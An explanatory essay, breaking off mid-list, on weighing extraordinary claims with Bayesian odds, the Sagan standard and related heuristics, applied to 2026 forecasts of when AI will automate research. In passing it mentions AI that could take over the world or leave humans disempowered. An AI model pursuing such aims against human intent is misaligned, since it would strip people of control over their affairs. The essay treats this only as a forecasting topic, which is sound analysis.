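# Heuristics for weighing extraordinary claims about future technology and timelines

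## The claims at issue and the tools for judging them

Claims about future technology often reach people long before anyone can test them. People who cannot study all the evidence usually rely on heuristics, short rules for reaching a judgement from a few cues and ignoring the rest. Some heuristics concern the content of a claim, others its history or the person who makes it. A razor is a heuristic for favouring or setting aside some kinds of explanation before examining the details. The best known is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. Heuristics save time and may well serve a layman better than trying to follow a technical argument, but they can also lead people to dismiss something true. They are unusually hard to apply well in the dispute over how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world, because the claims are very large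 and the dates very near.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a claim of this sort. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term refers roughly to the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

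The claim that a company is about to replace its scientists with software strikes one listener as too strange to take seriously. No company has ever done so, and extrapolated curves seem like weak evidence that one soon will. The listener is applying the Sagan standard, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

Another listener argues that earlier forecasts of this kind failed, so this one probably will too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has moved his date many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs his median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, as something like 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. The listener's argument depends on a reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new case with to get a starting probability.

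A third rule is to discount what people say when they profit from others believing it. This bears on the forecasters' biggest single source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and its researchers worked from internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic was preparing its stock-market debut at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). People can also have a motive to reject a claim. Sinclair's razor is the hypothesis that an informed person rejects a well-supported claim because accepting it would threaten their position or income.

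### What a timeline is a timeline of

In this debate, a timeline is a person's estimate, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The two main milestones are transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The two need not arrive together, because only transformative AI is defined by its effects. AGI could change little for years if it cost too much to run or if firms were slow to adopt it.

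People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued current frontier AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that this is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a distant mountain that hikers can see clearly from the valley, though once they are in the haze they can't say at which step they entered it. His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were not the ones people intended.

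The endpoint can also be something other than a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes three events: a system with particular abilities exists, it has some impact on the physical world, and human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return). Two people who both say "five years" may therefore be predicting different events, and someone who says "twenty" may agree with either of them.

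### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Strangeness, track record and motive bear on different parts of a judgement, and it helps to have a notation that keeps them apart. Let *H* be a claim and *E* a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim once the evidence is in:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The same formula holds for the claim's negation, ¬*H*. Dividing one by the other removes *P(E)*, which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

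$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability a person gives to the claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%.

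Suppose an office has a real fire on one working day in 5,000, so the prior odds are about 1 to 5,000. Its fire alarm rings on 95% of days with a fire and 1% of days without one, which makes the likelihood ratio 95. When the alarm rings, the odds of a fire rise to 95 to 5,000, a probability of just under 2%. The alarm is strong evidence, but fires are so rare that the staff are still right to suspect a false alarm.

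We can multiply likelihood ratios only if each takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose the alarm is ringing and someone also smells smoke. People smell smoke on 80% of days with a fire and on 2% of days without one, a ratio of 40. But if burnt toast is the usual cause of false alarms in this office, people might smell smoke on 40% of false-alarm days. The correct ratio, given that the alarm is already ringing, would then be 80 to 40, or 2, and the probability of a fire would be below 4%. Using the ratio of 40 would wrongly raise it to about 43%.

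The listener who finds the AI claim too strange is talking about the prior odds. So, for the most part, is the listener who has heard it before, although a bad record would also make the same speakers' word weaker evidence. The listener who points to the money is talking about the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company would announce that AGI is near with probability 0.9 if it were near and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so the announcement is weak evidence that AGI is near. If commercial pressure raises the 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio falls to 1 and the announcement is not evidence either way. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to make it when AGI was not near.

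The forecasters reason in much the same way about people inside the AI companies. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they note that some company researchers they respect expect automated AI research sooner than they do. They give this only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it later. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought AI could take over software engineering by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think so must count a little in favour. This inference is sound because a prior is a weighted average of what one would believe after seeing the evidence and after failing to see it. If the absence of the evidence would lower the probability, its presence has to raise it.

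### How far apart the forecasts lie

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. After that is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is what the group means by AGI. It was initially unclear whether the forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

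Other forecasters have set different tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms an expert in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single unified system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who probe it with text, images and audio. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page shows about 1,800 forecasters.

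| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Treatment of slowdowns unclear |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
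| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" | Later if companies or governments limit the pace |
| Metaculus, in Longterm Wiki's copy of March 2026 | First general AI system | September 2032 | None |
| Ord, for Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported by Lee, survey of April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

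The condition in the last row comes from the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It makes the median earlier by excluding scenarios where AGI never comes or comes after 2100.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. An AI that makes human researchers redundant at one company has passed a narrower test than one that beats strong professionals at most office work at a tolerable price. But definitions do not explain the whole gap, since Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to forecast the same milestone in April and their forecasts still differed by two years. When a reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the two men's predictions were not converging even as the supposed date approached, one of its authors agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

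Publication dates account for another part of the difference. The panel's figure and the Metaculus figure both predate METR's November report, and forecasts in this field change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. By March 2026 it had moved back more than a year earlier, and in late July Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032. Each median also summarizes wide disagreement or doubt. In the August 2025 version of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the middle half of the community's distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

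METR's report then changed several forecasters' views at once. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even on the most aggressive assumptions, their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. A newcomer who treats these forecasters as independent witnesses overcounts the evidence, since much of what they have in common is one report.

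Naam (2026) presented more reassuring evidence the same autumn. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared well-known forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast in *AI 2027* or by extrapolations of METR's benchmark results. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparably detailed figures. The most alarming and most reassuring evidence therefore come largely from different companies, and it is quite possible that both are accurate.

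### Why readers reach for short rules

Waiting would be a slow way to settle this. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, and the odds form of Bayes' rule makes it easy to see why. The distribution of Kokotajlo's that Ord discusses, from before the November update, gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, a median of 2030 and a one-in-ten chance of being more than 25 years away. A sceptic might give it a 2% chance by 2028. If the date passes and nothing happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome a probability of 73% and the sceptic 98%, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is only about 1.3. An observer who had thought the two views equally credible would now favour the sceptic by just 57 to 43.

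Most readers also cannot inspect the evidence for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other AI developers. That may be true, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's account of Anthropic's data, and METR describes much of the hidden material as open to several plausible interpretations.

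Deferring to the experts still leaves the problem of choosing among them, and many have a stake in the answer. For a company about to list its shares, the stake is financial. Others have political or professional stakes. Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast with a call to pause or slow frontier development, and people who want a pause have a reason to want the danger to look close. Researchers who have said for years that AGI is decades away have reputations to protect. Because the data are out of reach and the specialists are divided, a speaker's record and income are among the few things an outsider can look up, and it is not foolish to look. A listener needs even less information to object that a claim is too strange, since they can do so without knowing who is speaking, as long as they have some idea of what makes a claim extraordinary.

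## What makes a claim extraordinary

The Sagan standard is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, but the idea came out of eighteenth-century arguments over miracles. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken. He required less evidence for claims that were merely unfamiliar. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes his example of people in a hot country who hear that water turns solid in the cold. They need fairly strong testimony to believe it, but the report doesn't contradict anything they have seen, because they have never seen water in a cold place.

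In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that because witnesses sometimes lie or err, the less likely an event is, the more likely it is that a lie or an error explains the report. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi came close to the modern wording in a 1975 letter that called for "extraordinary proof". He remarked that a witness who reports two men shaking hands needs less support than one who reports two men floating in the air. Sagan's version had reached the *Washington Post* by December 1977, according to the American Dialect Society mailing list post *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*. His book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and the television series *Cosmos* made it famous. Neither Truzzi nor Sagan was the first to say it, since Skepticblog found almost the same sentence in a 1911 book defending photographs of spirits.

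### The standard in odds

Hume's comparison translates almost directly into Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim and *E* the report. The report makes the claim more likely than not when

$$P(H)\,P(E\mid H)>P(\neg H)\,P(E\mid\neg H)$$

The left side is the probability that the event happens and someone reports it. The right side is the probability that it doesn't happen and someone reports it anyway. Rearranging gives a precise version of the Sagan standard:

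$$\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}>\frac{P(\neg H)}{P(H)}$$

For a claim to be more likely true than false, the likelihood ratio of the evidence has to exceed the prior odds against the claim. An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, so it needs extraordinary evidence, meaning evidence with a very high likelihood ratio.

A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, so it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. One fairly strong piece of evidence, with a ratio of 10, raises the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Two independent pieces with a ratio of 30 each have a combined ratio of 900, which raises the probability to about 47%. Reaching 95% requires a ratio of about 19,000.

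The ratio is high mainly when the evidence would be hard to explain if the claim were false. *P(E|H)* cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*P(E|¬H)*. Suppose a man who says he is psychic names four playing cards in a row, each from a freshly shuffled pack. Someone guessing would manage this about once in 7.3 million attempts. But if one in 100 self-declared psychics without powers knows a trick that always works, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however many cards he names. Joseph Rinn, a friend of Houdini who investigated mediums, made the same complaint in 1911. Skepticblog quotes him as saying that no medium had ever produced phenomena under conditions that made fraud impossible.

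Very high likelihood ratios are more common than the word "extraordinary" suggests. Xu points out in *Strong evidence is common* that hearing someone say "I can juggle" is very strong evidence that they can. Most people can't juggle, but very few of them ever say they can.

### The Arbital test

The odds form does not specify which claims deserve a low prior. *Extraordinary claims*, from Arbital, a defunct online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, proposes a test based on two features that make a claim extraordinary. One is complexity or precise detail that the evidence does not yet support. The other is conflict with deep causal generalizations, which are regularities in how the world works at a basic level. Detail counts against a claim because every added detail is another way to be wrong. "A storm will hit the coast this week" must be at least as probable as "a storm will hit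 the coast on Thursday and sink two ferries".

Arbital excludes several common reasons for calling a claim extraordinary: that it would have extreme consequences, that acting on it would be expensive, or that few people believe it. Expert agreement is evidence for a claim if experts would be unlikely to accept it if it were false, but that evidence belongs in the likelihood ratio, as does a speaker's motive to lie.

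Arbital uses global warming as an example of an ordinary claim, as judged by someone who knows the physics but has not seen the temperature record. Carbon dioxide traps heat by absorbing infrared radiation, so adding enough of it to the atmosphere should warm the Earth. The damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions are irrelevant to this judgment because they don't change how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared. Suppose the average summer temperature in a country called Freedonia has never exceeded 30°C. The forecast of warming may conflict with that regularity, but the regularity is shallow. Summer temperatures vary far more than the properties of a molecule do, and they depend on how much carbon dioxide is in the air. A change early in a causal chain can easily alter what comes later, but it would be very odd if Freedonia's weather changed how a gas absorbs light.

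Another check is to ask what we would have learned if the claim had turned out to be false. If temperatures had not risen, we might have discovered that plants were growing faster and absorbing the extra carbon dioxide. That would have been quite believable, but new. A claim is still ordinary if it can fail only because of facts that nobody yet has solid reason to believe.

Under Arbital's test, the general claim that extra carbon dioxide warms the planet is not extraordinary, but a forecast of exactly 3.1 degrees by 2080 contains detail that the physics of the carbon dioxide molecule does not support. Arbital presents the test as a consequence of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of reasoning that gives simpler hypotheses higher priors. It does not derive the test from that ideal, so it is best to treat the test as good advice and not as a theorem.

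### Is automated research an extraordinary claim?

Some common reasons for calling a claim extraordinary fail Arbital's test because they don't lower the claim's prior. For the claim that AI will automate most research, these include that automation would upend science, that a pause would be costly and that most people don't expect any of this, all of which may be true. In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies the Sagan standard to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He starts by noting that most observers regard several of the movement's claims as extraordinary, including its ambitious expectations for AI and economic growth. On Arbital's test, that is not enough to make them extraordinary. His stronger point is that a claim needs more support than physical possibility and a few suggestive considerations.

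A believer would say that automated research doesn't violate any deep regularity. Human brains are physical systems and they do research, so physical systems can do research. Developers have also found that models trained with more data and computing power tend to get better at a wide range of tasks. If AI never managed to do most research, there would have to be an obstacle that nobody has yet identified, which makes the claim ordinary by Arbital's further check.

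A sceptic would dispute the comparison with carbon dioxide. Physicists can measure very precisely how much infrared a gas absorbs, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much training produces the ability to do original research. Believers rely on trends in test scores, which resemble Freedonia's summers more than the behaviour of a molecule. The sceptic could also cite a reader's comment on the philosopher Richard Chappell's essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), which argued that current models can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. If that is right and developers can't fix it with present methods, failure would not be surprising.

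The judge in the warming example has not looked at the temperature record. It's hard to find anyone in the same position with AI, because most of what people know about how abilities grow with scale comes from training and testing models. Someone who sets a high prior because of those trends, and then treats METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic as entirely new evidence, may be counting some of the evidence twice.

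Both sides should find it easier to agree that adding detail makes a claim less probable. "AI will automate most research eventually" specifies very little. Its probability falls if we add that today's methods will be enough, and falls again if we add that it will happen during 2027. Someone can consistently regard the original claim as ordinary and the dated one as extraordinary. Confident denials can contain unsupported detail too. "Not before 2100" excludes more than seventy years of possible discoveries, and anyone who says it with confidence needs a reason for excluding them.

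### Who decides what counts as extraordinary

Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that people have therefore used the word for whatever the majority rejects. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cold period about 12,900 years ago. Sediments from that time contain glass spherules and are rich in iridium, yet two critics called the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Truzzi defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, but this helps little because people expect different things.

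Deming would reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that a huge number of observations directly contradict. If people have seen a piece of lead fall a million times, a report that lead hangs in the air needs a million and one sightings to support it. By this definition, the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly was never extraordinary, because the heavy objects people had seen fall did not have wings or engines.

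Deming is right about the aeroplane, but his definition counts too few claims as extraordinary. He requires the earlier cases to match the new one in every respect, so a perpetual-motion machine of a new design would merely be novel. He says of cold fusion that if even one parameter of the experiment has changed, the balance of evidence is one to zero in favour of heat generation. Most physicists would rightly want more evidence, because well-tested theories also apply to apparatus that nobody has built before. Arbital's test handles these cases better because it considers how deep a regularity goes as well as how often people have observed it.

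The odds form answers part of Deming's objection because it needs no border between ordinary and extraordinary claims. A claim with a prior of 1 in 20 needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 to reach even odds, and a claim at 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,000. People will still disagree about priors, and Bayes' rule doesn't stop anyone from picking a convenient one. But naming a prior, unlike repeating the slogan, commits a person to how much evidence would change their mind.

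Critics also worry that the standard protects orthodoxy. The psychologist Mary Murphy, in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (2021), argues that claims count as ordinary when they fit prevailing theories and methods, which depend partly on who has been doing the science. Strict criteria would then favour the same kinds of scientist as before. In the same discussion, Richard Shiffrin opposed using the standard to block publication, while Eric-Jan Wagenmakers thought that extraordinary claims are so often false that publishing them pollutes the literature. Sagan would probably have sided with Shiffrin. Deming notes that Sagan organized scientific meetings on UFOs and considered hostility to novelty as much of a problem as gullibility.

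The standard protects orthodoxy if people apply it to each piece of evidence separately. Suppose three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, support a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 999. Together they bring it to about even odds. A reviewer who finds each study insufficient and then forgets it will still give the claim a 0.1% probability, no matter how many studies appear. Reviewers can avoid this by updating their estimate after each study, even when that study isn't enough to establish the claim.

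"Extraordinary" also doesn't mean "contrary to the majority". The software developer Hal Finney took the standard to mean that we need strong justification to depart from the majority view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, disagreed. As an example, he said he had been confident, based largely on economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. He wrote that real output had been trending downward but grew by 2.3% after the bank loosened its policy in 2013. Thorstad responds by citing Matthew Barnett, who checked the official data and found that output had not been falling before 2013 except in the Great Recession. Barnett also saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Even Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive.

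Thorstad presents this as a case for the Sagan standard, but his best points don't depend on that standard. Central banks do make expensive mistakes, and the size of an alleged mistake is not by itself a reason to doubt that it happened. But the growth figures looked much as they might have if Yudkowsky had been wrong, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1, and they would be weak evidence even for an ordinary claim.

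### The winning lottery number

Another objection is that people routinely believe very improbable things on ordinary evidence. Readers believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, even when the prior probability of that number was 1 in 10 million. If the paper prints a wrong number 1% of the time, a misprint seems far more likely than that particular result. Dividing 0.99 by 0.01 to give the report a likelihood ratio of 99 would make the probability that the number won only about 1 in 100,000, which is absurd.

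The mistake is in the denominator, which should be the probability that the paper prints *this* number when another number won. A misprint happens 1% of the time, and it could produce any of 9,999,999 wrong numbers. If they are all equally likely, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999{,}999}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01/9{,}999{,}999}=99$$

Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99%. The newspaper report was extraordinary evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 990 million, because a false report would almost certainly have given a different number.

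Laplace used the same kind of case two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagines an urn of 1,000 numbers and a witness, who lies one time in ten, announcing that number 79 was drawn. If his lies are equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the probability that he is telling the truth is still nine in ten. Laplace also considers an urn of black balls with a single white one. Suppose there are 999 black balls and the same witness announces white. If he has drawn a black ball and lies about its colour, he can only say "white", so the likelihood ratio is just 9 and the probability that he is telling the truth is about 0.9%.

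A neighbour who says he has won the jackpot is like the witness who announces the white ball, because people who falsely claim a jackpot all report the same result instead of one of millions. If one losing player in 10,000 would tell this lie or misread his ticket, the ratio is at most 10,000, and the probability that the neighbour won is about 0.1%.

Announcements that transformative AI is near resemble the neighbour's story more than the newspaper's report. Many mistaken forecasters predict the same few vivid outcomes, so the arithmetic that makes the lottery result credible doesn't support a vivid forecast. The objection therefore doesn't refute the Sagan standard, but it shows that we need to consider both how improbable the event is and how often people would make exactly that report if it were false.

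### Absurd claims and inconvenient ones

People seldom work out a prior before deciding that a claim is extraordinary. More often they go by whether it sounds absurd, which can mislead them. The astrobiologist Sean McMahon gives the example that every minute we breathe in a few of the molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This sounds ridiculous, but a textbook and some arithmetic are enough to establish it. A breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere has about that many times the volume of a breath. Once Caesar's molecules had mixed evenly through the air, each breath anywhere on Earth would contain about one. Most of them are nitrogen, which stays in the atmosphere for a very long time.

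Yudkowsky calls the habit of rejecting whatever sounds absurd the absurdity heuristic. He thinks it is roughly the reverse of judging something likely because it resembles a typical case, since a claim seems absurd when it is unlike anything we are used to. The heuristic works well enough when appearances are a good guide to causes, and it would have correctly led people to reject levitation. It works badly when familiar causes produce an unfamiliar result. Someone from 1800 would have found a voice call to another continent as absurd as levitation.

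The feeling that a claim is absurd is still some evidence against it. Suppose that 90% of false claims about future technology sound absurd when people first hear them, and so do 30% of true ones. Learning that a claim sounds absurd would then divide its odds of being true by three. A probability of 50% would fall to 25%, which is still far too high to dismiss the claim. Nobody has measured these percentages for claims about AI, and anyone who treats absurdity as decisive is assuming that almost no true claim sounds absurd.

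Arbital's *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, which attributes the phrase to the writer Gwern Branwen, illustrates this neglected counterpart to the Sagan standard with the example of a manager. A senior colleague told him that a new employee was not getting his work done. The manager liked the employee and had argued for hiring him, so the news was unwelcome, but bad hires are common. He put the prior odds that a new employee was a bad hire at about 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio of the report at about 10. The posterior odds were therefore 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%, and demanding a video recording and signed affidavits would have been unreasonable.

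It's easy to mistake an unwelcome claim about AI for an extraordinary one. "This model makes fewer programming errors than the last one" is an ordinary claim, even if it is unwelcome to a programmer, and it needs little more than a decent test. People who call every piece of AI news extraordinary will reject a good deal of ordinary evidence, and believers who accept every optimistic extrapolation make the opposite mistake.

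### Enough to believe and enough to act

A reader of Arbital's page on ordinary claims objected that it seemed to recommend acting as though anything more than 50% probable were true. The reader gave the example of a box with a 90% chance of containing $10 and a 10% chance of containing a letter bomb. Although the box probably contains money, only a fool would open it without checking.

What we should believe depends on the evidence, but what we should do also depends on what is at stake. A precaution is worth taking when

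$$p\times L>C$$

where *p* is the probability of the danger, *L* is the loss that the precaution would avert and *C* is the cost of the precaution. The threshold for acting is therefore *C*/*L*, which can be far below 50%. In the office with the unreliable fire alarm, the probability of a real fire was just under 2% when the alarm rang. The staff are right to suspect a false alarm, and they are also right to go outside. If leaving costs $400 in lost work and would avert a loss of $1 million in a real fire, leaving is worthwhile at any probability above 0.04%.

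The evidence that was too weak to establish the claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 may thus be strong enough to act on. Its likelihood ratio of 10 raised the claim's probability to only about 1%. We should still disbelieve the claim, but if it concerns a danger, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 1% of the loss it would avert.

*L* is the loss that the precaution would avert, which may be much smaller than the whole loss. If a measure has only a 5% chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold is twenty times as high as for a measure sure to work. *C* includes any harm the precaution does. Stopping AI development, for instance, might delay a useful medicine. Investigating further is often the precaution with the lowest *C*. House buyers pay for a check of the seller's title even though nearly all sellers own what they sell.

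### Chappell's argument for caution

Chappell applies this kind of reasoning to artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in general. He starts from the premise that superintelligence is only a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it and we shouldn't assume that politics will. He says we can't be confident that it is more than ten years away, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five. He also says we can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He finds it highly credible that people would gradually lose control of their affairs even without a sudden jump in capabilities. His last premise is that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. He thinks a risk is easily credible enough if there is a 1% chance that technology we can't be confident of surviving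 will arrive within a decade. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures.

People can accept the conclusion without believing that superintelligence is coming soon, and it leaves open what the measures should be. The commenter who thinks current models lack a crucial ability still rejected it, arguing that an arbitrary decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence and that little evidence singles out this one. The commenter added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and noted that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, caused great excitement in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose digital computer took another century. Chappell replied that this decade is not arbitrary, because AI has recently made surprising progress and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously.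 He also said that people in the 1840s could have thought continued rapid progress more likely than in an ordinary decade while being about 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

Chappell is more persuasive here, because the commenter's examples support disbelief and Chappell's argument needs only a 1% probability. The commenter's more damaging objection is that companies, governments and universities already work on AI risk, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. If that were right, *L* would be close to zero, and extra spending would be wasteful even at a probability much higher than 1%. To answer this, a safety researcher would need examples of work on present systems that is likely to apply to later ones. Chappell said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment.

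### Pascal's mugging

Arguments from small probabilities and enormous losses also face an objection called Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. A stranger asks for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to kill 10²⁴ people if the victim refuses. The victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10¹⁵. The expected loss from refusing is then a billion lives, so minimizing expected loss means handing over the money. If the victim names a lower probability, the mugger can threaten more people, so anyone who always minimizes expected loss can be exploited by someone who makes a large enough threat.

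One response is to limit how much any outcome can count, however many people it affects. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, though any cutoff looks arbitrary. The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the prior in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on one person, since very few people can be in such a position. This penalty is compatible with Arbital's rule that large consequences do not make a claim extraordinary if it applies only to the claim that one person has such power over so many others. It would then apply to a claim that one donor's next $10 will determine the fate of humanity, but not to a forecast that AI will change everyone's life.

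Chappell's 1% is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. People wear seat belts when the chance of a fatal crash on that trip is well below one in a million, and nobody accuses them of giving in to a mugger. But they have good accident statistics, while the mugger's victim is only reluctant to set the probability at zero. The objection therefore has some force against Chappell if his 1% also comes merely from a reluctance to rule things out. Readers of his essay argued over a related point. One thought that people should move their probabilities some way towards those of credible people who disagree with them. Another answered that far more people believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and asked whether Hinduism should get more than 1% too. The first reader replied that supernatural claims conflict with a basic scientific worldview and near-term AGI doesn't. That distinction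 is fair and close to Arbital's test, but lack of conflict with science does not justify any particular probability.

Uncertainty alone can't justify assigning 1% to every unrefuted claim, since no more than a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%. Chappell's figure has to rest on his specific reasons, which are the recent pace of progress and the experts who take the possibility seriously. Those reasons would need to supply a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to move someone from one in a million to 1%, but only about 10 to move someone from one in a thousand.

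## How improbable transformative AI is before its details are examined

People who find near-term transformative AI too wild to believe rarely say what prior they are starting from. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what that prior might be. He admitted that such forecasts had at first struck him as wild too.

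He suggests that when people find a claim too wild but can't fault the argument for it, they are usually thinking about the matter in some simple way that makes the claim seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener can doubt this without knowing anything about her product, because there may be millions of startups and hardly any end up like Google. That comparison gives the listener a prior, and the founder then has to explain what makes her company different.

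Karnofsky forecast that AI able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. In defending these forecasts, he compared them with the record of past AI forecasts and with what one might expect of an average century, of a research field a few decades old and of an economy that grows by a few percent a year.

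### Few centuries can be the most important

Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI might settle who or what runs the world for billions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill had already argued against claims of this kind, first in 2019 and later in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If humanity has a long future, a vast number of people will live, and only a few of them can be among the most influential. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that we are among those few is tiny.
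2. Someone who concludes that they live at the pivotal moment should suspect an error, since errors of reasoning are far more common than pivotal moments.
3. The arguments that we live at such a moment are not strong enough to overcome so low a prior.

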